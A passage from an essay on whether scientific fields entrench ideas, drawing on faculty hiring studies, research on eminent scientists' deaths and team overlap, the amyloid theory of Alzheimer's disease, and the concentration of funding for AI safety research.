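Citations are no easier to interpret. Across six fields of science and engineering, *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists* reports that researchers at elite institutions published 8.5% more papers in their first 15 years than those elsewhere, but received 62% more citations. These figures are not adjusted for differences in co-authors. The work may have been better, or more people may have noticed it. Some of the advantage probably comes from the institution's name, since Wapman and colleagues cite research in which prestigious affiliations helped papers get accepted when reviewers could see who wrote them.

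A larger dataset weakens earlier evidence of gender bias. Clauset reported that women from elite universities ended up 15% further down the ranking than men from the same universities. Wapman and colleagues later found that men and women moved up and down the ranking at similar rates in 82 of 107 fields, and that women were less likely to move down in the other 25.

Recent studies examine candidates' connections. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities in the Computer Science coauthorship network* (2025) found that professors at top-ranked departments are at the centre of the coauthorship network. When the researchers added simulated collaborations between doctoral students and people at highly ranked institutions, the students' predicted jobs improved. This is a model's prediction, and real introductions might do less. Dies, Liu and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Forecasting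 faculty placement from patterns in coauthorship networks*, point out that earlier studies rarely checked whether such patterns can predict where an individual candidate will be hired. Larremore proposes running controlled trials of hiring, as researchers have done with peer review. Until someone does, no one will know how much of the hierarchy is due to merit.

### Whether ideas travel with the people

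Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore suspected that the hierarchy affects ideas as well as careers. Researchers often settle their interests and habits during the doctorate, so ideas from prestigious departments should spread more easily "regardless of their merit". Good ideas can spread this way too. Feynman diagrams, a method of picturing and calculating how particles interact, spread through physics when universities hired a small group of postdoctoral researchers from one institution.

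In *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) tested the suspicion on five computer science topics. They searched the titles of 200,476 publications by 2,583 professors for keywords supplied by experts in each topic. They counted a department as adopting a topic through hiring if the first person to work on it there was a newcomer who had published on it before arriving or within two years afterward. If the first person was an existing member of staff, they counted the topic as having arrived some other way.

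Morgan and colleagues found 241 adoptions, 88 of them (37%) through hiring. Some of these would be coincidences, since a newcomer may just happen to be the first to publish on a popular topic. To estimate how many, they shuffled the paper titles at random among the professors and counted again.

| Topic | Adoptions through hiring | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design | 48% | 21% |
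| Incremental computation | 39% | 20% |
| Topic modelling | 35% | 23% |
| Quantum computing | 32% | 22% |
| Deep learning | 35% | 34% |

Hiring made a statistically significant difference for every topic except deep learning, which Morgan and colleagues suggest may have been popular enough to spread without new staff. For the other four topics, the excess over chance was 10 to 27 percentage points, so the figure of 37% overstates what hiring contributed. But Morgan and colleagues think they undercounted adoptions through hiring, because searching only titles misses relevant papers.

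Of the adoptions through hiring, 81% carried an idea from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one. Most professors move in that direction whatever they study, so this does not mean that ideas from prestigious universities had special appeal.

Morgan and colleagues then simulated how far an idea could spread through the hiring network of all 205 departments. Each idea started in one department. Every department that adopted it had one chance to pass it along each of its hiring links, with a probability of success *p* that represented the idea's quality. Ideas with a high *p* spread widely from almost anywhere, though even the best were unlikely to reach the whole network from the least prestigious departments. Weaker ideas spread much further if they started at a prestigious department.

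Let *d* be 0.1 for the most prestigious tenth of departments, 0.2 for the next tenth, and so on. Prestige and quality traded off so that two ideas reached roughly the same number of departments if they had the same value of −*p* / ln(1 − *d*). An idea from the top tenth with a *p* of 5% therefore spread about as far as one from the second tenth with a *p* of 11%, or one from the fifth tenth with a *p* of 33%. Letting ideas also jump between unconnected departments, as they might through conferences or journals, helped the least prestigious departments a little, but the top ones kept most of their advantage.

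"Quality" here means only the chance that a department takes up an idea, so a false idea that is easy to teach could have a high *p*. The simulation shows that an idea's origin can matter more than its appeal, but not that false ideas spread further than true ones. It also assumes that good ideas are equally likely to start anywhere. If prestigious departments have better ideas on average, some of their advantage is deserved, which is the merit objection again.

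Professors seem to take their topics with them when they are hired. In *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring*, Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore traced 107,039 American professors up to 2023 and found that 37% worked in a different field from their doctorate. Of these, 77.5% worked on the same field's topics before and after they were hired. Many had already been working on their new department's subject, but 34.5% of those who changed fields continued with the subject they had trained in, so roughly one professor in eight brings in another field's topics. These professors took 1.7 years longer to get their first post than colleagues hired within their own field, but then published 22% more papers in five years. Hiring them gives a field some protection against lock-in, although most come from neighbouring fields that may share its assumptions.

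Professors at the same university may also hold rival theories and teach them to their own students, so the concentration of training in a few universities exaggerates the concentration of ideas. *An analysis of doctoral prestige and faculty composition in Canadian mechanical engineering programs* compared the two levels for more than 1,100 professors. It found that 22% of institutions had trained 78% of the professors, while 40% of doctoral supervisors had trained 60%. Training was much more evenly spread among supervisors, who are more likely than universities to pass on a particular idea. A small field has less protection from entrenched ideas if its few training programmes share one agenda, as could happen with AI safety fellowships.

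American universities clearly select new faculty by where they trained. For hiring to lock in an idea, they would have to select people who favour that idea, and Morgan and colleagues have only indirect evidence that they do. Some topics arrived with new staff, but nobody recorded whether departments had turned down candidates with rival ideas. The hiring studies also don't track what happened to an idea after it failed a fair test. Morgan and colleagues' simulation could not do this, because its departments never give up an idea they have adopted. They suggest a version in which a department could drop an idea, for instance when everyone there who works on it has left.

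## Leading scientists' deaths and tightly linked teams: evidence from the life sciences

Hiring records show where professors trained, but not whether an established leader keeps rival ideas out of a field. A direct test would remove the leaders of some fields at random, and early deaths come close to this. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this idea using the deaths of 452 eminent American life scientists between 1975 and 2003. All were still doing research when they died, and their median age at death was 61.

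### How the study matched subfields

Azoulay and colleagues took each paper that one of these stars published as last author, the usual place for the head of the laboratory, in the five years before death. They then used an algorithm from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to find papers on similar subjects from their keywords, titles and abstracts. They counted each star's paper and the similar papers as one subfield. The algorithm ignores citations and co-authorship, so a subfield could include people who had never worked with the star or cited the star's work. Half of the 3,076 subfields had fewer than about 60 papers when the star died.

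Ira Herskowitz, a yeast geneticist, died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. In 1998 his laboratory had published a paper in *Science* on how yeast forms spores, and the algorithm found 72 papers related to it. For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues looked for other 1998 papers in *Science* that had a similar number of authors and citations and whose last author was a living star within five years of Herskowitz's age. Ten qualified, including one on the hepatitis C virus by Alan Perelson, who had earned his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. The papers related to each of the ten formed a control subfield.

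The study compared subfields that had lost a star scientist with 31,142 control subfields. The two groups published at similar rates before the deaths and both slowed down afterwards, so the effect of a death is the difference between the two declines. For example, if yearly papers fell from 100 to 80 in the control subfields and from 100 to 87 in those that lost a star, the measured effect would be a rise of about 9%.

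### What happened after a star died

Papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the control subfields, while papers by people who had never written with the star rose by 8.6%. Research grants followed the same pattern. The collaborators had also lost a valuable colleague, so their decline does not show that their ideas had been weak. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) found that collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by a lasting 5% to 8% after a star died unexpectedly.

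Most of the outsiders' extra papers became highly cited. The table shows how the number of outsiders' papers changed at each citation level, measured relative to all biomedical papers from the same year.

| Outsiders' papers | All deaths | Expected deaths | Sudden deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +9% | +14% | +3% |
| Least-cited quarter | −3% | +4% | −10% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% | +16% | +9% |
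| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% | +24% | +28% |
| Top 1% | +38% | +40% | +36% |

Sudden deaths are a better test, because a star who expects to die can prepare chosen successors. In the online appendix, Azoulay and colleagues report that the overall rise after sudden deaths was small and not statistically significant. The rise in highly cited papers was about as large as after expected deaths, which makes that finding more reliable. It still amounts to few papers, because only about one in fifty of the outsiders' papers in these subfields was in the top 1% by citations before the deaths.

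Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the star's established competitors. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research and on papers from outside it.

### Why outsiders had stayed away

Few of the stars directly controlled funding or publication. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, and only three edited journals. Excluding them hardly changed the results.

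The number of papers by outsiders rose by 13% after the death of a star scientist with more citations than the median, compared with a statistically insignificant 4% after other stars' deaths. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019), they do not think that stars turned newcomers away on purpose. People with different ideas seem to have stayed away because researchers in the subfield had already agreed on which questions to ask and how to study them.

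A tightly linked group of researchers could keep deterring outsiders from a subfield after its star died. After the deaths of more-cited stars, outsiders' papers rose by 14% in subfields where researchers seldom formed tight groups of co-authors, and by 7% where they often did. The star's collaborators may also have deterred outsiders through their control of grants. Where more of them had recently served on NIH panels, outsiders' papers did not rise, while elsewhere they rose by 14%.

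These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because some of the differences were not statistically significant, and subfields with a close circle may differ from others in ways that also affect entry. The study therefore makes direct control by the stars an unlikely explanation, but does not establish how much their friends on grant panels mattered.

### Whether the new work was better

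Citations show that other scientists used the outsiders' papers, which is some evidence of quality. But scientists may also cite a paper because it is new to the subfield. The study did not test whether the outsiders' findings held up better than the star's.

The outsiders also did not overturn what the star had believed. Azoulay and colleagues used an index of disruption, which is high when later papers cite a work without also citing the sources it built on. The number of highly disruptive papers did not increase. In the subfields of the more-cited stars, entry also tended to rise more where the star's recent papers had drawn on newer ideas than other scientists' papers had. This does not fit the picture of an ageing leader defending an outdated theory. Deaths at 61 or older had almost no effect on entry, although Planck's remark would suggest that they should matter most.

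The outsiders published no more in total than before. They offset the new papers by writing fewer in other subfields, and nobody knows how valuable those unwritten papers would have been. In the working paper's abstract, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the published version, they called the implications for social welfare "ambiguous" and made no policy recommendation.

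That caution seems right. The study is good evidence that a leader's presence affects who enters a subfield and which ideas they bring. It is much weaker evidence of lock-in, because nobody recorded whether the leaders' ideas had failed a fair test before the leaders died.

### Whether overlapping teams confirm false claims

A field's agreement is weaker evidence if the same few people keep confirming their own results. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, judged such agreement against an outside standard. They collected 51,292 published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular human gene, and compared them with data from LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots measured the effects of thousands of substances on cells. A claim counted as replicated if the LINCS L1000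 data showed an effect in the same direction.

The published claims were right about the direction 56% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They were right 60% of the time where the robots' measurements were consistent across cell types, doses and durations. To study the teams, Danchev and colleagues used the 2,493 claims that had both consistent measurements and support from more than one paper.

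Danchev and colleagues measured the overlap between two papers by dividing the number of authors they share by the total number of different people who worked on either. Suppose three papers support a claim. The first has four authors. Two of them also wrote the second paper with two new colleagues, and the third paper has different authors. The first two papers share two of six people, an overlap of 1/3, and the other two pairs have no overlap. The average overlap is 1/9, so the claim's independence score is 8/9. A score of 0 means the same people wrote every paper. The researchers scored shared methods and shared references in the same way. They also used the Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality from the hiring studies, to check whether a few authors dominated the work on a claim.

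Papers with an author in common reported the same direction of effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams. But the odds of replication were 6.3 times as high for claims whose authors were most independent as for claims whose authors were least independent. If the least independent claims had a 50% chance of replicating, the most independent would have about an 86% chance. When a few authors dominated the papers supporting a claim, even a claim with many papers was about as likely to replicate as one from a single paper.

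The robots' measurements had not passed through journals or been interpreted by the teams that made the claims. An overlapping team's high rate of agreement therefore does not show that its claims are right. The measurements contain errors, but random errors alone would not favour independent teams.

The study's design does not establish the cause. *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, a post on a statistics blog, suggested that outside laboratories may prefer to study results that are more likely to generalise. The claims they avoided would then replicate less often, even if overlap did no harm. Evans replied that outside laboratories could hardly know in advance which claims were right. Danchev added that if shaky claims had merely been left to their original teams, those teams should have published conflicting results,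 but they almost never did.

Their replies make it likely that overlapping teams confirm some of their own mistakes, but do not rule out selective publication. Outsiders might test a false claim, fail to confirm it and publish nothing, which would leave only the original team's papers on record. When a reviewer objected to wording that implied causation, Danchev and colleagues agreed that they had found only associations. The study also does not directly test the Zollman effect, because it measured shared authors and methods, not how freely separate teams exchanged results.

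Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, followed 28,504 biomedical subfields from the deaths study and found that citations suddenly collapsed in 4,480 of them. Collapse was more likely if the people citing a subfield were socially close to those who worked in it. Papers in more than 80% of the collapsed subfields later acknowledged new grants, and funding fell more slowly than it had risen.

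This is closer to showing persistence after failure, but citations can fall without a failed test, because scientists also stop citing work once they have answered its questions. Evans co-wrote both this study and the one on drugs and genes, so by the reasoning in both papers, their agreement counts for less than agreement between separate teams.

Kang and colleagues also describe a leader who did have direct control, Piero Anversa, who claimed that stem cells could regenerate damaged hearts. He reviewed hundreds of papers for a leading journal in his field and served on NIH panels. Other researchers could not reproduce the work, and journals retracted more than 30 related papers amid claims of fabricated data. Few of the 452 stars held comparable positions, so his case is weak evidence of how leaders usually affect a field.

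### How far this carries to alignment

Few leaders of alignment research have retired or died, so nobody can repeat the study of life scientists' deaths in alignment. Job changes are a poor substitute because researchers choose when to leave an organisation, often over disagreements about its work, and may keep their influence on the field afterwards.

The biomedical results might not hold in alignment research. In subfields that had been especially active in the five years before the scientist's death, the rise in outsiders' papers was only half as large and not statistically significant. Technical AI safety research is also growing quickly, so it may take in new people and ideas whether or not its leaders stay. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that gatekeeping may help a new field by letting researchers build on shared assumptions and methods.

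The study of leading life scientists' deaths warns against applying its findings to fields that depend on expensive equipment, where the rules for access probably favour insiders, and leaves open whether they apply to industry. Alignment research at the frontier labs takes place in industry and depends on expensive equipment. Some experiments need a company's newest models, and the company decides who may use them. Direct control over access could therefore matter more in alignment than it did in the life sciences. The age of the field's leaders offers little reassurance, since *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the deep learning revolution, cites the deaths study to support the view that leaders' position and influence often matter more than age alone.

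The finding about overlapping teams is easier to apply to alignment because it does not depend on a leader leaving. Anyone can count the authors, models and datasets shared by a set of alignment papers. An equivalent of the robots' measurements is harder to find. Researchers could build one for claims about present models by running the same experiment on many systems, but not for claims about superintelligence.

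Without such a standard, it is easy to mistake agreement for strong evidence. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that researchers who share more assumptions, methods and data are more likely to confirm one another's findings, whether or not those findings hold more widely. Five alignment papers reporting that a method works may provide little more evidence than one if they all test it on the same model and share most of their authors.

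## The amyloid theory of Alzheimer's disease

The amyloid theory has been the leading explanation of Alzheimer's disease, the most common form of dementia, for more than three decades. According to the theory, a protein fragment called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain, forms sticky plaques between nerve cells and triggers the damage that leads to dementia. Most experimental drugs have targeted amyloid, and most of those have failed. Critics accuse the theory's supporters of keeping rival ideas out of journals, grants and jobs. This is probably the best-known modern accusation of lock-in. It combines the claim that the theory is wrong with the claim that its rivals never got a fair chance, though either could be true without the other.

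### How the theory came to lead

In 1906 the German doctor Alois Alzheimer examined the brain of a woman who had developed dementia in middle age. He found plaques between her nerve cells and tangles inside them. Later researchers traced the tangles to a protein called tau. In 1984 scientists identified amyloid-beta as the main component of the plaques. In 1991 researchers linked an inherited form of the disease to mutations in the gene for the larger protein that amyloid-beta comes from.

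The best argument for the theory is still genetic. Mutations in three genes raise amyloid levels, and people who carry them develop Alzheimer's before 65. The disease cannot have caused the mutations, so in these families it must start with the genes. In the mid-1990s, a biotechnology company put a mutated human gene into mice, which developed plaques and lost their memories. Removing the amyloid partly restored their memories. Scientists at the time thought they had solved the mystery, according to Quanta Magazine (2022).

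But these inherited cases are only about 5% of the total. If the common form has other causes, the genetic and mouse studies are a poor guide to it. APM Reports (2019) traces the field's direction to the 1970s, when a few neurologists and leaders of the new US National Institute on Aging argued that mental decline in old age was the same disease as the rare one in middle age. They told Congress that enough money would soon bring a cure.

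Other early findings also raised doubts. In 1991 a pathologist found plaques in the brains of elderly people who had died without dementia. Among patients, the amount of amyloid in the brain areas for memory and thought did not match the severity of symptoms. Sceptics suspected that something else was killing the nerve cells and that the plaques were a consequence.

### How rival ideas fared

In interviews published in 2019, more than two dozen scientists described what happened when they pursued other explanations. Ruth Itzhaki of the University of Manchester had found herpes virus in the brains of people who died with Alzheimer's. Nearly half a dozen journals rejected her paper before a less prominent one accepted it. In 2004 she applied for a fellowship that the Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, offers for work that may challenge orthodoxy. One reviewer gave her top marks,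 but another called the role of infections "a fringe topic", and the application failed because of two dismissive reviews. In 2010 a reviewer objected to another of her proposals because few of her papers had appeared in leading journals, so earlier rejections had become a reason to reject her work again.

Rachael Neve, who co-led the 1987 discovery of the first amyloid gene, said that an official at one of NIH's institutes told her to collaborate with amyloid researchers or expect no more grants from the institute. Nikolaos Robakis of Mount Sinai said that one of his postdoctoral researchers left for a safer subject after seeing reviewers reject his proposals without discussing them. Raymond Tesi, who wanted to develop a drug against brain inflammation, could hardly get a meeting with investors or drug companies. He said that every company asked the same few leading academics what to do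 and got the same answer.

These people had competed for funding and lost, and any competitive system turns down good proposals. Nobody compared the success rates of equally good amyloid and non-amyloid proposals. But Neve and Robakis had both helped to build the genetic case for amyloid, so they had no obvious reason to want it discredited. Dennis Selkoe of Harvard, one of the theory's leading advocates, conceded that he had no doubt broader research would have brought more progress. He blamed small budgets and denied that anyone had set out to block other approaches. Paul Aisen of the University of Southern California, another advocate, disagreed that more openness would have helped.

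Estimates of amyloid's share of the field vary widely. Tesi, a competitor, guessed that it received 90% of all public, charitable and commercial spending in 2015. Piller (2022), in *Blots on a field?*, reported that NIH was spending about $1.6 billion that fiscal year on projects that mentioned amyloid, roughly half its Alzheimer's budget. Selkoe and Jeffrey Cummings replied to Piller in a letter, which UsAgainstAlzheimer's reprinted as *Letter from Leading Alz Researchers*, that only about 16% of the drugs in development were based on the theory.

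The last two figures are compatible, because a project can mention amyloid without assuming that it causes the disease, and in a count of drugs, one in a small early trial counts the same as one in a large late trial. By 2022, drugs based on rival theories made up a substantial share of those in development. We can't infer from this what their share was in the 1990s, when budgets were far smaller and each refusal of funding mattered more.

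### The failed trials

Piller counted hundreds of trials of amyloid treatments that had produced "few glimmers of promise". In March 2019 the company Biogen stopped two large trials of the antibody aducanumab because it did not seem to help. According to Scientific American's *A Harder Look at Alzheimer's Causes and Treatments*, Biogen said several months later that it would seek approval after all because a new analysis suggested that some patients on the highest doses in one trial had benefited. The US regulator approved the drug, but Biogen later took it off the market.

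Supporters argued that the failed drugs removed too little amyloid, removed the wrong form of it, or were given too late. Some of these explanations were reasonable. Many of the early drugs barely reduced amyloid, so their trials did not test the theory.

Several companies tested drugs that block the enzymes that produce amyloid-beta, and patients who took them did worse on cognitive tests than those on placebo. Researchers mostly attributed this to side effects. In a comment on Alzforum's *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ∗56, Accused of Image Manipulation*, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine called that interpretation the biggest mistake in the search for treatments. He argued that the drugs had worked as designed and had made the disease itself worse. He still believed amyloid played a role, but concluded that the harmful kind builds up inside nerve cells, where these drugs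 did not help.

### The manipulated paper of 2006

A fraud allegation against a 2006 paper later became part of the case against the theory. In the paper, published in *Nature*, Sylvain Lesné, who worked in Karen Ashe's laboratory at the University of Minnesota, and his colleagues reported finding a new soluble form of amyloid-beta in the brains of engineered mice. They also reported that young rats injected with it became much worse at remembering such things as the position of a hidden platform in a maze. Thomas Südhof, a Nobel laureate, told Piller that the paper gave the theory an "important boost" at a time of rising doubts. By 2022 about 2,300 scholarly articles had cited the paper.

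Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, then examined the paper's images. Many were Western blots, in which proteins separated by size appear as bands. Natural bands never match exactly, but when Schrag overlaid two sets of bands from the paper, their correlation was 0.98, where 1 means identical. He and the image analyst Elisabeth Bik found suspect images in more than 20 of Lesné's papers, and independent experts largely agreed.

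Most of the 2006 paper's authors retracted it in 2024. It was the most cited paper ever retracted, according to *Researchers plan to retract landmark Alzheimer's paper containing doctored images*. *Retraction Note* (Lesné, Koh and colleagues, 2024) cites signs of splicing, duplication and "the use of an eraser tool". Lesné disagreed with the retraction. Ashe said she had not known of any manipulation. She agreed to the retraction reluctantly, Medical Xpress (2024) reports, because she believed her later research had confirmed the finding. Journals have since withdrawn several other studies that supported the theory, according to Ars Technica's *What's the deal with Alzheimer's disease and amyloid?* (2026). One of them, by Reed, Hofmeister and colleagues, had reused an image from the 2006 paper.

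Little of the theory rested on Lesné's result. The genetic evidence and the first engineered mice were at least a decade older, and Ashe pointed out that no trial had targeted the form of amyloid in the paper. Selkoe and Cummings wrote that the paper had "minimal, if any, impact" on the theory. Both had ties to drug companies, but Mathias Jucker of the University of Tübingen also told Alzforum that the field would have developed the same way without it. The paper probably did affect research on soluble clumps of amyloid. NIH funding for that research rose from almost nothing to $287 million in 2021, and experts told Piller that Lesné and Ashe had helped cause the rise.

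Selkoe and Cummings also claimed that the field had "policed itself", since other laboratories could not confirm the finding. In 2008, Selkoe did publish his own failure to detect the protein. But most of the others who tried and failed published nothing, partly because journals had little interest in negative results and partly because researchers hesitated to contradict a famous colleague. The paper stayed in the literature for 18 years, which is better evidence that the field corrects itself poorly than that the amyloid theory is false.

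### Lecanemab and donanemab

The first two convincing positive trials came soon after the scandal. Both tested antibodies that remove amyloid, in people with mild symptoms and confirmed amyloid in the brain. Van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues (2023), in *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, measured decline on an 18-point scale of thinking and everyday function, while the donanemab trial mainly used a 144-point scale. The table draws on figures collected by Demir and Karakuş Dilbaz (2026), in *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease*, who warn against ranking the two drugs because the trials differed in their patients and methods.

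| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Length | 18 months | 76 weeks |
| Average decline on the main scale, drug v placebo | 1.21 v 1.66 points | 10.19 v 13.11 points |
| Difference on the main scale | 0.45 points (27% less) | 2.92 points (22% less) |
| Difference on the 18-point scale | 0.45 points | 0.70 points |
| Brain swelling on scans, drug v placebo | 12.6% v 1.7% | 24.0% v 2.1% |
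| Brain swelling with symptoms, drug group | 2.8% | 6.1% |
| Deaths, drug v placebo | 0.7% v 0.8% | 1.9% v 1.1% |

Donanemab slowed decline by 35% in patients whose brains contained less tau. Across the whole trial, investigators attributed three deaths in the drug group and one in the placebo group to treatment. With both drugs, brain swelling was much more common in people with two copies of the APOE ε4 gene variant. On lecanemab, it affected 33% of these patients and 5% of those without the variant. European regulators therefore exclude people with two copies from treatment.

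In both trials, the drugs slowed decline but did not, on average, restore lost abilities. If decline is steady, the placebo group in the lecanemab trial would have reached the treated group's 18-month score at about 13 months, which means the drug delayed the disease by roughly five months.

### Whether patients notice the difference

The donanemab trial defined a meaningful change as 5 points for people with mild impairment and 9 for those with mild dementia. The average benefit was 2.92 points. *Monoclonal antibodies against beta-amyloid protein (lecanemab and donanemab) should not be used* cites this shortfall as a reason not to prescribe the drug. Demir and Karakuş Dilbaz caution that researchers disagree about using such thresholds, which describe change in one person, to judge a difference between group averages. An average benefit of three points could mean that every patient declined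 by three points less, which few would notice, or that a quarter declined by twelve points less and the rest did not benefit.

Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, summarised a review of 17 trials with 20,342 participants in *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer's drugs show no clinically meaningful effect* (April 2026). The reviewers judged the drugs' effect on cognition and disease severity to be absent or trivial and advised researchers to pursue other mechanisms. Many Alzheimer's specialists objected. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) reported that 12 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had missed their main goals and three tested aducanumab, which left one trial each for lecanemab and donanemab. Bart De Strooper of University College London said that pooling the trials "turns therapeutic progress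 into statistical noise".

De Strooper is right that trials of abandoned drugs are a poor guide for a patient deciding whether to take lecanemab, but the benefit is not large even when those trials are left out. Robert Howard, also of University College London, observed that the gains in individual trials were generally around 2% of the tests' range and were statistically significant only because the trials were so large. Some patients may also have realized from side effects that they were receiving the real drug, which could have raised their scores.

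Later data are more favourable but less reliable. *Donanemab in early symptomatic Alzheimer's disease* (2026) reports benefits that increased over three years. By then the trial no longer had a placebo group, so the researchers compared patients who started treatment early with those who started late and with patients outside the trial.

### Was the theory wrong?

These results count heavily against one version of the theory, in which plaques are what keeps the disease going once symptoms appear. Donanemab cleared nearly all visible amyloid from the brains of about three-quarters of the people who took it, yet the treated group still lost, on average, more than three-quarters as much ability as the placebo group. The results, including the small benefits, are compatible with a more modest version, in which amyloid starts a process that later continues without it. The mutations support this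 version.

A current trial should help to decide whether earlier treatments came too late. In *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*, the drug's manufacturer, Eli Lilly, is giving donanemab or placebo to about 3,000 people who have no symptoms yet, with the main data due in November 2027. If donanemab clears amyloid but the people taking it decline as fast as those on placebo, supporters of the theory will find it much harder to blame late treatment. They could still say that even this trial started too late, since the first changes in the brain can precede symptoms by 15 years or more.

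### Were the alternatives starved?

Given the testimony and Selkoe's concession, rival ideas probably received less support than they deserved, at least until the 2010s. It is much less certain that patients lost a cure as a result. Daniel Alkon, a former NIH scientist with a rival drug of his own, estimated in 2019 that the field would otherwise be 10 or 15 years ahead, but nobody can check this. Guth (2026) reviewed 567 Alzheimer's trials and found uniformly negative results for drugs aimed at amyloid, tau, inflammation, metabolism and the connections between nerve cells. He suspects that the field defined the disease badly and treated people too late, whatever the target. The failures of rival drugs don't settle the question either, because an idea that has had little basic research may still be poorly developed when it reaches its first trial.

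*Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer's drugs* (Bell, 2026) described the results of a mid-stage trial of diranersen, which lowers tau levels, as the clearest evidence yet that such drugs might improve cognition. By November, *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) had reported that patients on one dose declined 38% less after 96 weeks, a difference of 1.09 points on the same 18-point scale and more than twice lecanemab's effect. But the trial missed its main goal, higher doses did not work better, and by the end all the patients knew they were taking the drug. A larger trial has to confirm the result.

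If it does, the case that tau research deserved more funding earlier will be stronger. Many researchers think amyloid triggers the changes in tau, so the disease could still begin with amyloid.

### The four conditions

The field had fairly few gatekeepers. Zaven Khachaturian, who oversaw NIH's early Alzheimer's funding, said that amyloid supporters spread through drug companies, journals and NIH review panels. Money was so scarce that one or two hostile reviewers could block a proposal that others admired. Such concentrated control would make Alzheimer's unusual, since the study of eminent life scientists' deaths found that very few of them directly controlled grants or journals. The control was also incomplete, because NIH always paid for some work on tau and inflammation, and the Alzheimer's Association, which had turned Itzhaki down, later gave Tesi's company $1 million.

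The only evidence on how the field selected new researchers is personal testimony. Malú Tansey, who studies inflammation, gave her first university talk as a junior professor in 2002. A senior colleague stood up and told her that inflammation had nothing to do with Alzheimer's, and she has since worked mainly on Parkinson's disease. Several others told similar stories. Nobody has traced which students in the field found posts, though researchers have done this for American professors in general.

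Alzheimer's research had stronger tests than the accusation of dogma suggests. Its researchers can run placebo-controlled trials, which people trying to align superintelligence cannot, and those trials repeatedly produced results that the amyloid theory's supporters did not want. The weakness was in how supporters interpreted the results. They could attribute a failed trial to targeting the wrong form of amyloid, giving the wrong dose or treating patients at the wrong stage of the disease, so the theory could survive many failures.

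The theory kept its leading position after failures, but persistence was sometimes justified. Lecanemab missed its main goal in an earlier trial of 854 people because the researchers had required an 80% chance of a worthwhile effect at 12 months and estimated only 64%. Its developers continued because the 18-month results looked better, and the larger trial supported those results.

Selkoe also told Piller in July 2022 that the theory would be "very much under duress" if the three drugs then in late trials against soluble amyloid all failed. Lecanemab, which binds to soluble forms, succeeded within months. This was a lenient test, because the theory could pass it with one modest success among three drugs.

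## Who pays for alignment research

Alzheimer's researchers who doubted the amyloid theory could at least apply to a public agency with a budget in the billions. Alignment researchers outside the frontier labs rely far more on private donors, and most of that money comes from one organisation, Coefficient Giving. It supplied about 72% of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). A team that Coefficient Giving turns down has few other sources of large grants.

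### The main funders

Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the $7 billion it has given across all causes came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so Coefficient's employees find and assess the grants.

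Coefficient Giving's funding for AI safety has grown quickly. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). In August 2026 alone, the funder committed $352 million.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, could be the second-largest funder in 2026. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began as a way for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to give away money. The Astralis Foundation pools contributions from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees. Manifund, which compiled the figures, runs a website where donors fund publicly posted proposals.

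### How concentrated the funding is

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones. A market with one funder would score 10,000, and one with a hundred equal funders would score 100. The table applies the index to Manifund's figures, in millions of dollars.

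| Funder | 2025 | Share | Share squared | Expected 2026 | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 5,218 | 1,000 | 54.0% | 2,916 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 0 | 250 | 13.5% | 182 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 112 | 200 | 10.8% | 117 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 28 | 100 | 5.4% | 29 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | – | 100 | 5.4% | 29 |
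| SFF | 35 | 6.2% | 38 | 64 | 3.5% | 12 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 0 | 45 | 2.4% | 6 |
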